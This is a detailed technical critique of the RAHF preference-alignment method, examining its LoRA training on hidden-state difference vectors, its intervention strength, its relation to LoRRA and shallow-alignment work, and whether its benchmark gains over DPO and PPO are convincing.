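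These experiments compare the predictions of two models on one input, whereas RAHF, the method Liu and colleagues describe, compares hidden states and always changes the instruction. Dual is the closest to these experiments because it also compares two models. The mechanism still looks much the same in each case, with the opening words largely determining what follows.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the pattern. Young proves that the training signal from a position equals the covariance between the expected harm after that token and the gradient of the token's log-probability. If every reply starting with "Sorry" is harmless and every reply starting with "Sure" is harmful, nothing after the first word can change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute no signal. If later tokens affect the harm slightly, their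 signal is weak.

The proof covers training that scores complete outputs and penalises drift from the base model, as RLHF does. Behaviour at later positions can still change, because a language model uses the same weights at every position, so a change learnt from the first token can affect the hundredth. Young also places methods that act on internal activations outside the framework. RAHF's last step is one of these, since it sets a target for the hidden state at every recorded token, whether or not the outcome is already settled. However, the target only helps at a given token if it still carries information there.

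Dual's first step is supervised fine-tuning, which Young's proof does not cover. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that fine-tuning has the same bias, because early tokens affect every later prediction and so receive gradient from more terms of the loss than late tokens do. SCIT can give a shallow result for a different reason. Equation 1 uses only whole-response totals, so a model can satisfy the contrast term if the opening sentence of its response depends strongly on the instruction and the rest does not.

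Much of the information in preference data may also be near the start of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on shortened responses from several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, the source of RAHF's preference pairs in the ACL version. The reward model trained on full UltraFeedback responses scored 73.9% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better response higher. Training on the first half of each response gave 73.3%, and training on the first quarter gave 63.6%. Similarly, DPO on another dataset worked as well with half of each response as with all of it, but with a quarter it brought no improvement over the starting model on the second version of AlpacaEval.

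If a typical response has 250 tokens, Dual's 64-token limit keeps about a quarter of it, which was too little in these experiments. But Dual's two models train on the long responses first, and RAHF shortens only what it records from them. The final model's changes also aren't limited to its first 64 tokens, because the weight update applies throughout its answer. An update fitted to opening tokens may not be useful 300 tokens later, though, and benchmark averages are a poor way to find out. *Shallow Preference Signals* warns that training on shortened responses may raise scores while moving models further from what people value.

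More recent work suggests that shallow effects aren't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. Training in stages raised the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that goes through an assessment phase before deciding how to reply. Its divergence from the unaligned model extends past the first few tokens and over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

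The activation difference might also appear to fade over the response partly because of which tokens are measured. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tests whether a simple classifier can detect harmful content from a model's hidden states partway through an answer. The classifier does much better when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and use the hidden states there instead of those at the answer's own tokens. The signal at the inserted marker grows clearer as the answer gets longer. RAHF records only the response's own tokens, so a late difference vector close to zero would not prove that the model no longer represented which assistant it was meant to be. Recording both runs at a marker inserted every 50 tokens or so would be an easy way to check.

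## Training the low-rank update to reproduce the difference

The third step trains a LoRA to reproduce the shift, because each new query would otherwise need its own difference vectors, and computing them would mean running the first-step models under both instructions for every answer.

### LoRRA: training a LoRA on hidden states

In LoRRA, Zou and colleagues take ordinary questions with answers and put each one into three templates, one neutral, one with a positive instruction and one with a negative instruction. The frozen model processes all three versions, and the positive and negative ones supply the contrast vector v at each target layer. The loss is

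L = Σ over layers l of ‖ H_LoRA(l, x) − [ H(l, x) + α v(l) + β u(l) ] ‖₂

H(l, x) stands for the frozen model's hidden states over the answer in the neutral version x, and H_LoRA(l, x) for the corresponding states with the LoRA switched on. Double bars denote length. The vector u(l) is an optional fixed direction for the concept, and β is its weight. A mask leaves out all positions before the answer.

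*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes LoRRA as using the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. That description fits the reading vector u better than the contrast vector v. Zou and colleagues set β, the weight on u, to zero in their honesty experiment, so only the contrast vectors affected the result.

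In that experiment the two instructions were "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the text came from Alpaca, which is not specifically about honesty. Zou and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA, where a model must give the one true answer a higher probability than false answers that repeat common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

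| Model | No control | Fixed vector | LoRRA | Contrast vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 31.0 | 34.1 | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 35.9 | 42.4 | 47.5 | 54.0 |

Telling the models to be more truthful had not raised their scores. LoRRA raised them by more than 11 points with almost no extra computation in use. Contrast vectors raised them further but needed over three times the computation for each answer. Zou and colleagues call the two methods' performance similar, which understates gaps of 5.6 and 6.5 points. Some of the gap on the 7B model may come from the choice of layers, because the contrast vectors reached up to layer 29 and LoRRA stopped at about layer 20, where training was more stable.

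They also used LoRRA to make models less immoral and power-seeking in text-based games. The 7B model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game reward was nearly unchanged, going from 19.5 to 19.4, so changing its hidden states did not noticeably hurt its play.

### From LoRRA to equation 6

Liu and colleagues kept LoRRA's loss almost unchanged. Equation 6 of the ACL version, with H in place of their A to avoid confusion with the LoRA matrix, is

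L = ‖ H_LoRA(p) − ( H_base(p) + α v ) ‖₂

Here p is an instruction and v is the difference vector. The main change is that RAHF computes v with the first-step models and applies it to the base model, whereas Zou and colleagues computed it with the same frozen model that they then shifted. Liu and colleagues also replaced the templates for single concepts with their two fixed instructions, left out u, and used text from preference data.

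Suppose the base model's hidden state for "weight" at layer 14 is (0.6, 0, 1.0). The difference vector for that token was (0.5, −0.3, 0), so with α = 5 the target is

(0.6, 0, 1.0) + 5 × (0.5, −0.3, 0) = (3.1, −1.5, 1.0)

The target vector has a length of 3.59, about three times the original's 1.17, and its direction differs by 47 degrees. These figures come from an invented example in which the difference vector is half as long as the hidden state, and real differences may well be smaller in proportion. But α = 5 is a large multiplier in any case, and it makes the target a state that neither instruction produced.

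LLaMA2 rescales a hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it, so the next layer responds to the new direction and hardly at all to the extra length. But each layer adds its output to the unscaled hidden state, and the same addition turns a vector three times as long by only about a third as much. The extra length therefore makes the shift harder for later layers to undo.

Equation 6 defines a separate target for each recorded layer relative to the base model's hidden state at that layer, so the shifts don't accumulate across layers. If part of the shift at layer 10 carries through to layer 12, the LoRA only has to supply the remainder there. Adding vectors directly to a running model doesn't correct for shifts carried over from earlier layers, and Zou and colleagues had to recompute their contrast vectors layer by layer because each change affected the layers above. This may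 be one reason they multiplied contrast vectors by only 0.25 when adding them directly but used α = 5 for LoRRA.

Liu and colleagues call equation 6 a mean squared error, but they write it as a plain length without the square. The square matters because a small update can't match every target exactly. Suppose three tokens in nearly identical contexts need shifts of 0.5, 0.5 and 5.0 in some entry, and the update can only give all three the same shift. Squared error is smallest at the mean, 2.0, and plain distance is smallest at the median, 0.5. If the training code measures plain distance token by token, a few extreme difference vectors, including any caused by wrong labels, have limited influence. With squared error they could have a lot. The noise resistance that Liu and colleagues wanted from RAHF may therefore depend partly on whether the code squares this distance.

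### How the update learns the shift

The LoRA matrix B starts at zero, so the first gap between the hidden state and its target is exactly α times the difference vector, or (2.5, −1.5, 0) in the example. The first gradient therefore pushes the hidden state along the difference vector. Backpropagation carries this gradient back through the layer to the LoRA matrices, but only B changes on the first step, because A has no effect on the output while B is zero.

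Zou and colleagues attached their LoRAs to the query and value weights of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The query weights are used to determine which earlier tokens matter to the current one, and the value weights determine what information it takes from them. The LoRA has to produce the shift by changing what each token takes from the text before it, because it can't add the difference vector to a hidden state directly.

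A hidden state at layer 14 depends only on layers up to 14, so the error there trains only the LoRA matrices at or below that layer. The lowest LoRA matrices affect every target, while the highest affect only one or two. Nothing above the last target layer is trained. The loss also has no term for the next word, so it doesn't measure what the model would write. The base model's frozen upper layers have to turn unfamiliar hidden states into sensible text, and whether they can depends on how large the shift is.

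The instructions affect this training only through v. When the model with the LoRA processes text without either instruction, as in LoRRA's neutral template, it can reduce the loss only by storing the shift in its weights. After training, the user needs neither the instructions nor the first-step models. Liu and colleagues list the additional LoRA parameters among their method's limitations, but this limitation is minor. LoRAs of rank 8 on the query and value weights of five layers contain 655,360 parameters, less than one for every 10,000 weights in the model.

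The training budgets differ a lot more than the loss does:

| Setting | LoRRA, honesty | RAHF-SCIT | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| α | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps | 40–80 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.000009 |
| Learning rate × steps | 0.012–0.024 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

If the last step used an Adam-type optimiser, as Liu and colleagues did elsewhere, the last row gives a rough limit on how far any one weight can move, because such an optimiser changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. Dual trains for five times as many steps as SCIT, but its weights can move only about a seventh as far, a limit close to LoRRA's. The same α therefore needn't produce the same shift in the two variants, because α sets the target and the training budget determines how near the model gets to it. Dual's smaller budget may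 also guard against the mismatch between its two models.

### Which instruction, and which model

Equation 6 uses the same p in both terms, but Liu and colleagues don't specify which instruction it is. In LoRRA, the equivalent input is the neutral template. Their description of the training data also suggests a neutral input, since it puts each query after a "Human" label and each response after an "Assistant" label, with no place for an instruction. But this isn't conclusive, because SCIT's first step must insert instructions into that format. Liu and colleagues also give the final model the preferred instruction when they plot its activations.

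If the LoRA is trained on neutral text, it learns to produce the whole shift from the query and the answer so far. If the preferred instruction comes first, the base model's hidden state already reflects part of the desired behaviour, and the LoRA learns to exaggerate it. A model trained with the instruction but used without it would receive inputs unlike those in its training and might lose some of the effect.

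There is less doubt that the LoRA sits on the base model. The symbol for the unmodified model is π_base, and Liu and colleagues say that all their models start from the same fine-tuned base. They also justify SCIT's drift penalty by stability on "the original model", which would make little sense if the LoRA sat on the SCIT model. If RAHF-Dual put the LoRA on the preferred model, which already gives better answers, it would be an addition to Preferred-SFT, and some of its score would come from ordinary fine-tuning. With the LoRA on the base model, everything the final model learns in this stage has to come through the difference vectors.

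### Comparison with distilling a prompt

A simpler way to make an instruction unnecessary is to distil it into the model's weights. The researcher puts a good instruction before each query, records the model's next-token probabilities, and trains a copy of the model to reproduce them from the query alone. The copy then behaves roughly as if the instruction were always there.

A version that matched hidden states instead of probabilities would use h⁺, the hidden state under the preferred instruction, as its target. RAHF's target is h⁰ + α(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁰ is the base model's own state and h⁻ is the state under the dispreferred instruction. If h⁰ were halfway between h⁺ and h⁻, the two targets would be the same at α = ½. They are close in the example, where h⁺ is (0.9, −0.2, 1.1) and RAHF's target at α = ½ is (0.85, −0.15, 1.0). At α = 5, the target is ten times as far from the base state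 as at α = ½, so RAHF trains the model to reproduce an exaggerated version of the instruction's effect.

Subtracting the dispreferred run removes whatever effects the two instructions share, such as the effect of starting with a paragraph about an assistant, while distillation keeps them. But distillation compares the final probabilities, so a model that wrote nonsense would have a high loss, whereas it could have a low loss under RAHF.

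In Zou and colleagues' honesty experiments, LoRRA helped where asking for truthfulness had not, which is some evidence that contrast and exaggeration achieve something an instruction doesn't. *Representation Tuning*, a course project from June 2024, gives a closer comparison of training signals. It trained honesty vectors into a model using a loss based on the angle between the vectors and the model's hidden states, and compared this with fine-tuning on honest or dishonest prompts using a loss on the output tokens. The hidden-state loss shifted the model's output more strongly in the intended direction, and the trained model was partly resistant to later steering. Because this loss depends only on the angle, the method needs no target size like the one α sets in RAHF.

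### Comparison with contrasting the output scores

RAHF could also do without the last step by applying its contrast at the output. For every possible next token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, which it then converts to a probability. One could run the base model, the model under the preferred instruction and the model under the dispreferred instruction side by side, and choose the next token from

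z = z⁰ + α ( z⁺ − z⁻ )

where the z's are the three sets of logits. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (π⁺/π⁻)^α and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token with a probability of 0.2 under the preferred instruction and 0.1 under the dispreferred one gets a factor of 2 at α = 1 and a factor of 32 at α = 5.

The logit method has nearly the same form as the formula behind DPO, with the logarithm of π⁺/π⁻ as the reward. The sum of this reward over a response is the score implicit in SCIT's first step. The main difference is that the logit method rescales at every token, while the DPO formula rescales once over whole responses.

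Shifting a hidden state and contrasting the logits look like the same operation at two different depths, but they are guaranteed to match only if the computation in between is linear. Let f be everything that the model does from the shifted layer to the logits. If f(h) = Wh + c for some fixed matrix W and vector c, then

f( h⁰ + α(h⁺ − h⁻) ) = Wh⁰ + c + αW(h⁺ − h⁻) = f(h⁰) + α[ f(h⁺) − f(h⁻) ]

The left side is RAHF's target after the remaining layers, and the right side is the logit formula. If the remaining computation instead just replaces negative entries with zero, both methods still give 3.1 for the first entry of the example, but they differ on the second. RAHF's shifted state has −1.5 there, which becomes 0. The logit method processes the three states separately, so their second entries of 0, −0.2 and 0.1 become 0, 0 and 0.1, and the result is 0 + 5 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.5.

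For small shifts, almost any f is close to linear, so the two methods would nearly agree. But RAHF uses a large α and targets layers around the middle of the network, with more than ten layers above them, so there is little reason to expect close agreement. Liu and colleagues relate their difference vectors to the probability of a response under each instruction. That relation applies to the runs in which they recorded the vectors, and the final model's probabilities need not change by the same ratio. A direct comparison with the logit method would show whether working on hidden states has any benefit beyond avoiding the two extra runs.

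### How strong the intervention should be

Liu and colleagues trained both variants with α at 1, 5 and 10. They scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval and on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. One of the six, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems.

| Variant | α | AlpacaEval, % of wins | Leaderboard average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIT | 1 | 70.28 | 55.78 | 17.66 |
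| SCIT | 5 | 87.44 | 57.27 | 16.60 |
| SCIT | 10 | 67.50 | 57.72 | 17.13 |
| Dual | 1 | 73.74 | 56.10 | 16.38 |
| Dual | 5 | 86.98 | 56.58 | 15.16 |
| Dual | 10 | 70.67 | 55.65 | 9.25 |

They expected performance to rise with α and then fall, because a weak shift does too little and a strong one disrupts the model's hidden states, and they consider this confirmed by the results. The AlpacaEval scores fit this pattern well. Both variants gain at least 13 points between α = 1 and α = 5, then lose at least 16. The leaderboard average also fits for Dual, although it varies by less than one point. It doesn't fit for SCIT, whose average keeps rising up to α = 10.

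About 70% of SCIT's gain in the average score comes from TruthfulQA, which rises from 45.80 to 52.34 and then 53.96. Five of the six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, only compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, so a model can do well on them while its own writing deteriorates. AlpacaEval judges written answers, so damage to fluency should show up there first.

GSM8K also requires writing, and Dual's score there falls from 16.38 to 9.25, a drop far too large to be noise with 1,319 test problems. SCIT's GSM8K score hardly changes, even though it loses 20 points on AlpacaEval, so a general loss of writing ability can't fully explain SCIT's drop. Perhaps its answers at α = 10 exaggerate some quality of the preferred instruction that the judge dislikes but that doesn't interfere with arithmetic. For Dual, a larger α also multiplies the mismatch between its two models, which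 might explain why it loses some basic competence and SCIT doesn't.

The first version of the paper contains another sign that the shift makes the model unstable. Liu and colleagues generated text from RAHF with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and they attributed the need for it to "the instability caused by directly controlling the representation layer". In the ACL version they applied the same penalty to every method. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ablation doesn't show how each α would perform without the penalty.

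The value of 5 came from Zou and colleagues, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't choose it to suit AlpacaEval. With only three values tested, the best setting could be 3 or 8. The best setting may also depend on the number of training steps, which determines how much of the shift the model acquires.

### Whether the method needs a weight update

The target in equation 6 is a hidden state, so training weights to reproduce it is slightly indirect. A small module that computes a correction from a layer's hidden state and adds it to that state is more direct. In *LARA*, Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) tested such a module on a frozen model with 1.5 billion weights. The module normalises the hidden state, compresses it to 128 numbers, expands it back to full size and adds the result to the original.

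They compared these modules, placed at six layers, with a LoRA of similar size. The modules had 2.39 million trained parameters and the LoRA had 2.18 million. After fine-tuning on code, perplexity (lower means the model predicts text better) fell from 5.34 to 1.70 with the modules and 1.75 with LoRA. On general instructions, LoRA had the lower perplexity, 6.74 against 7.50. They also trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset that RAHF used in its ACL version. The modules ranked the preferred response higher in 62.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 61.3% for LoRA and 55% for the untrained model.

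Ekin and colleagues conclude that the two approaches match on preference training, but the modules had a worse held-out DPO loss, 0.763 against 0.666 for LoRA. A model identical to its reference has a loss of 0.693 (ln 2), so by this measure the modules did worse than no training. The modules ranked slightly more pairs correctly but were too confident about the ones they got wrong.

For RAHF, the appeal is being able to adjust the strength after training. Ekin and colleagues multiply the module's correction by γ when the model runs, so that γ = 0 gives the original model and γ = 1 the trained one. A user can also scale a LoRA that hasn't been merged, so their claim that weight updates don't offer this control is too strong. One training run could replace separate runs for several values of α, but only at or below the strength used in training. With modules at six layers, perplexity rose from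 1.71 at γ = 1 to 7.31 at γ = 2 and 219 at γ = 3. With a single module in the middle of the network, it rose only from 1.96 to 5.51. Ekin and colleagues suspect that the overshoot accumulates from one module to the next. RAHF should prevent that during training because each layer has its own fixed target, but these targets can't prevent it if someone scales up the finished update afterwards.

Equation 6 does not require a LoRA. A module that adds its output directly to the hidden state could train on the same targets, and in the DPO test one module at a middle layer matched six. The LoRA's practical advantage is that it merges into the weights and then adds no computation, while the modules add a little under 0.2% to the computation for every token. The modules keep the base model intact, so the same model can switch between several sets of preferences. Ekin and colleagues kept seven sets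 of modules on one model with 33 MB of extra memory. However, they trained their modules on text and preference pairs, and a module that fits code well may still poorly reproduce hidden states under an instruction it never processes.

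## Results on helpfulness

Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on whether RAHF makes a model more helpful, one for each version of the paper. Both start from LLaMA2-7B and compare RAHF with RLHF-PPO, DPO and other baselines, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | First version, December 2023 | ACL version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset | UltraFeedback |
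| Data behind the base model | Alpaca | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset |
| Test prompts | 200 | 805 (AlpacaEval) and 80 (MT-Bench) |
| GPT-4's task as judge | Choose between the model's answer and the dataset's preferred answer | Choose between the model's answer and text-davinci-003's (AlpacaEval), or grade the answer out of 10 (MT-Bench) |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | Described as a setting for RAHF | Applied to all methods |

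Scores aren't comparable across the two columns, so the order of the methods is more informative. That order changed a lot, with PPO coming first in the first experiment and last on AlpacaEval in the second.

### Anthropic's data: close to PPO

In the first experiment, GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the dataset's preferred response. It had to write a one-sentence comparison and then choose A or B as the "more helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer, with no option for a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

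| Method | Win rate | Standard error on 200 prompts | Prompts behind PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-PPO | 0.879 | 0.023 | – |
| RAHF-Dual | 0.869 | 0.024 | 2 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 0.827 | 0.027 | 10 |
| DPO | 0.653 | 0.034 | 45 |

PPO leads Dual by only two prompts, which is negligible. Its lead over SCIT is about one and a half standard errors and could also be due to chance. DPO is too far behind for chance to explain the gap. GPT-4 and the human volunteers both put PPO slightly ahead of the two RAHF variants.

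The first version therefore supports the modest and interesting claim that RAHF can come close to PPO without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It doesn't support Liu and colleagues' stronger claim, in the introduction to the ACL version, that RAHF outperformed RLHF.

The gap to DPO is harder to interpret, because the first version describes the repetition penalty as a setting for RAHF and the baselines presumably generated their answers without it. Models of this size often repeat themselves without such a penalty, so some of DPO's 17 to 22 point deficit may come from decoding and not training. The ACL version fixes this by applying the penalty to every method. The comparison may still favor RAHF, though less, because a value of 1.2 suited RAHF and DPO or PPO might do better with a milder penalty or none.

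### UltraFeedback: a small lead over DPO

For the ACL version, Liu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. They describe its labels as human preferences, but the labels derive from ratings that GPT-4 gave to answers from various language models. GPT-4 is also the judge in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so the scores on these benchmarks mostly measure agreement with GPT-4. Using GPT-4 for both labelling and judging should help every method that learns from the labels, so it doesn't obviously favour RAHF.

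AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple instructions, with reference answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022. MT-Bench has 80 harder questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question, and GPT-4 grades every answer out of 10. The last column gives the Open LLM Leaderboard average.

| Method | AlpacaEval, % of wins | MT-Bench, both turns | Leaderboard average |
|---|---|---|---|
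| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 5.506 | 57.27 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 5.736 | 56.58 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 5.678 | 56.50 |
| Preferred-SFT | 73.48 | 4.772 | 55.94 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 4.541 | 55.39 |
| RLHF-PPO | 44.69 | 4.784 | 56.22 |
| Base model | – | – | 54.94 |

SCIT leads DPO on AlpacaEval by 3.76 points, or about 30 prompts. The standard errors are roughly 1.2 points for SCIT and 1.3 for DPO, so the lead is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference. Dual leads DPO by 3.30 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. The models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably estimate these leads somewhat more precisely.

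However, this calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of test prompts. Each score comes from a single training run, and a different random seed would produce a different model and score. Nobody knows how much RAHF's score varies between runs. The lead also depends on the intervention strength. At α = 1 or α = 10, both variants trail DPO by about ten points or more.

On MT-Bench, Dual scored 0.058 points higher than DPO, and SCIT scored 0.172 points lower than DPO. Each score averages 160 grades, so Dual's lead totals about nine grade points, which two answers improving from poor to good would produce. Average grades for these three methods ranged from around 2 in maths and coding to around 9 in the humanities. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 3, each final score is uncertain by more than 0.2 points, and the differences are too small to rank the three methods.

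In the detailed MT-Bench results, the first-turn average of 6.013 for Preferred-SFT is almost certainly a misprint. It would put plain fine-tuning ahead of SCIT's 5.925, but the eight category scores for Preferred-SFT average only 5.156. The final score of 4.772 is the average of 5.156 and the second-turn score of 4.388.

The text also overstates the MT-Bench results. Liu and colleagues write that RAHF had the highest first-turn score in six of the eight categories. In their own table it leads in four:

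| Category, first turn | Best RAHF score | Best baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9.50 (Dual) | 9.60 (DPO) |
| Role-play | 8.00 (SCIT) | 7.00 (DPO) |
| Reasoning | 5.20 (Dual) | 5.10 (DPO) |
| Maths | 3.40 (Dual) | 2.30 (DPO) |
| Coding | 2.60 (Dual) | 2.80 (PPO) |
| Extraction | 4.03 (Dual) | 5.60 (DPO) |
| STEM | 8.70 (SCIT) | 9.10 (DPO) |
| Humanities | 9.35 (SCIT) | 8.90 (DPO) |

The paper singles out reasoning, role-play and STEM as areas where RAHF is notably better, but DPO leads in STEM and RAHF's margin in reasoning is 0.1. The table also favors RAHF by taking the better of its two variants in each row. The paper claims that RAHF beat every baseline on the follow-up questions, but only the Dual variant did, scoring 5.276 against 5.206 for DPO and 5.088 for the SCIT variant.

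The leaderboard averages are even closer, with Dual 0.08 points above DPO. Dual's average is 1.64 points above the base model's, but the gain is less than 0.1 without the TruthfulQA test. SCIT also gains on most of the other tests, and without TruthfulQA its average is still about 0.9 points above the base model's. These tests measure what a model knows, so training that targets the style and quality of answers should change the scores only slightly.

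The human volunteers could declare a tie, unlike GPT-4 in the first experiment. The table gives percentages from the RAHF model's side.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIT against DPO | 41 | 38 | 21 |
| Dual against DPO | 35 | 43 | 22 |
| SCIT against HIR | 79 | 19 | 2 |
| Dual against HIR | 74 | 21 | 5 |
| SCIT against PPO | 88 | 11 | 1 |
| Dual against PPO | 88 | 9 | 3 |

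If each percentage point is one comparison, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as SCIT's 41 to 21 about 1.6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Dual's 35 to 22 about 11% of the time. About four in ten comparisons with DPO were ties, so most users probably wouldn't notice much difference between the models.

Most of RAHF's leads over DPO are too small to be convincing alone, but RAHF is ahead in nearly every comparison on AlpacaEval, on the leaderboard and with the volunteers. This consistency is better evidence than any single lead, though it is weaker than it looks because every test scored the same three trained models. A lucky RAHF run or an unlucky DPO run would affect all the results.

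Neither RAHF variant is consistently better. Dual was ahead in the first experiment and on MT-Bench, while SCIT was ahead on AlpacaEval, the leaderboard and the human comparisons with DPO. Liu and colleagues attribute SCIT's better leaderboard result to the mismatch between Dual's two models, but Dual had the same mismatch in the evaluations where it was ahead.

### Why PPO fell from first to last

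PPO did well in the first experiment and poorly in the second, although the algorithm and model size were the same. In the first, it beat the dataset's preferred answers 88% of the time, and volunteers liked it slightly more than either RAHF variant. In the second, it lost more than half of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 and scored 29 points below Preferred-SFT. In 100 comparisons between PPO and RAHF-Dual, volunteers preferred RAHF-Dual 88 times and PPO three times.

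A properly working PPO run should rarely do worse than plain fine-tuning on the same preferences. Other developers did far better with RLHF at the time. According to Xwin-LM's *Xwin LM 13B V0.1* (2023), the model card for a family of LLaMA2 models, the 7B version won 87.82% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with text-davinci-003 in September 2023, and RLHF was crucial to its performance. That is about twice the PPO score of 44.69 from Liu and colleagues and slightly above SCIT's score. The Xwin-LM developers measured their own model and trained on different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that RLHF can score far higher than 44.69 on a model of this size.

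On MT-Bench, PPO was level with Preferred-SFT, scoring lower on the first turn (4.68 against 5.16) and higher on the second (4.89 against 4.39). On the leaderboard, it was slightly ahead of Preferred-SFT and had the highest GSM8K score of any method (17.51). PPO training therefore left general abilities largely intact, but both GPT-4 and people disliked the model's answers, possibly because they were short, bland or repetitive.

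PPO's weak result could have several causes, including a poor reward model. Liu and colleagues also weighted the drift penalty by 0.2, which would hold the model close to the base model if the rewards were small in comparison. The base model had been trained on Anthropic's shorter conversational answers and may already have been weak on AlpacaEval. The paper doesn't report its AlpacaEval or MT-Bench score, so it isn't clear whether PPO made the model worse or failed to make it better. Either way, the ACL version's RLHF baseline is a single unsuccessful PPO run.

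This leaves DPO as the only meaningful baseline. It did reasonably well on LLaMA2, but the comparison still wasn't quite even because RAHF's last step used the second part of the training text and DPO did not.

### Mistral-7B

Liu and colleagues repeated part of the ACL experiment with Mistral-7B instead of LLaMA2-7B. They tested RAHF-Dual, DPO and Preferred-SFT, but not SCIT, HIR or PPO.

| Benchmark | RAHF-Dual | DPO | Preferred-SFT |
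|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, % of wins | 94.19 | 91.63 | 87.24 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.04 | 5.54 | 5.44 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 6.08 | 4.81 | 4.83 |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 6.06 | 5.18 | 5.14 |

RAHF's AlpacaEval lead over DPO is 2.56 points, or about 21 prompts, which is again about two standard errors. Changing the starting model mattered far more than changing the training method. Preferred-SFT, which is plain fine-tuning, gained almost 14 points from the switch to Mistral, and this put it level with the best RAHF result on LLaMA2.

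On Mistral, Dual beat DPO by 0.88 points on MT-Bench, about fifteen times its lead on LLaMA2. This is the largest advantage over DPO that Liu and colleagues report with GPT-4 as judge in the ACL version. Most of it comes from the follow-up questions, where Dual led by 1.27 points, which is odd because RAHF's training involved no second turns. Dual's score fell by 0.92 between the first and second turns on LLaMA2 but rose slightly on Mistral, where DPO's and Preferred-SFT's fell by 0.6 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues take the Mistral results as evidence that RAHF generalises across base models. But they don't explain why it handled follow-up questions so much better on one model than on the other, and with a single run, the difference could be due to chance.

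The DPO baseline may also have been weak. It scored 4.4 points higher than Preferred-SFT, its starting point, on AlpacaEval but only 0.04 higher on MT-Bench. DPO can do much more than that on a model of this kind. *ZEPHYR* describes a 7B chat model that also starts from Mistral-7B and trains with DPO on answers ranked by a stronger model, and reports that it beat LLaMA2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench. The recipe before DPO was different, so DPO doesn't explain all of that result. Still, such a small gain over Preferred-SFT suggests that the settings carried over from LLaMA2 didn't suit Mistral.

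### Longer answers and higher scores

Judges tend to prefer the longer of two answers, even when the extra text adds little. AlpacaEval's developers warn on their leaderboard page that GPT-4 may favour longer outputs and that win rates correlate with length. They add that human annotators show the same bias, and that it isn't clear whether longer answers are more useful in practice. The volunteers' agreement with GPT-4 therefore doesn't rule out an effect of length, which may have influenced both.

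Preference training often makes answers longer, so length could favour one method over another. Liu and colleagues don't report answer lengths for any method in either experiment. They do print some example answers, and in the first version two of these come from simple factual questions, one on how loud a sound must be to harm hearing and one on when the circus was invented. Counting the words gives this:

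| | RLHF-PPO | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the hearing answer | 86 | 86 | 47 | 18 |
| Words in the circus answer | 113 | 65 | 63 | 35 |
| GPT-4 win rate in the first experiment | 0.879 | 0.869 | 0.827 | 0.653 |

The methods with higher win rates gave longer answers in both examples, apart from one tie. Two examples selected by the researchers can't establish a pattern over 200 prompts, and some of the extra words are useful. Both RAHF answers about the circus correctly name Philip Astley and 1768, which DPO's answer leaves out. But PPO's circus answer is the longest and the worst, since it places the first performance in Paris in 1485, almost three centuries too early. If DPO's answers were generally this short, length may explain much of its poor score in the first experiment.

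In the ACL version the difference in length is less obvious. One example asks for an executive summary of a lottery website. DPO's answer has six numbered sections, Dual's has four and SCIT's has eight. Liu and colleagues call both RAHF answers more comprehensive and insightful than the others, but their detail is unreliable because none of the models could look at the website. DPO's answer mentions a "Best Newcomer" prize from 2019, Dual's mentions one from a different event in 2017, and PPO's describes the company as a marketing agency.

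The last example asks for a table of the planets' dimensions. The RAHF tables contain errors, though Liu and colleagues describe them as accurate. Dual's table gives Mercury a mass of about 302.6 million kilograms, which is roughly a million billion times too small. SCIT's gives Mars a diameter of 6,371 kilometres, which is Earth's radius, and lists distances in kilometres under a heading for astronomical units. AlpacaEval's developers warn in the software's documentation, *alpaca eval*, that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy, which would benefit answers like these.

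Length could account for RAHF's whole lead over DPO on AlpacaEval even if its effect were not very large. SCIT's 87.44% win rate against text-davinci-003 corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1, and DPO's 83.68% to about 5 to 1. If longer answers alone had raised SCIT's odds by 36% relative to DPO's, no difference in quality would remain. Counting words in the saved outputs would show whether SCIT's answers were longer than DPO's, and by how much.

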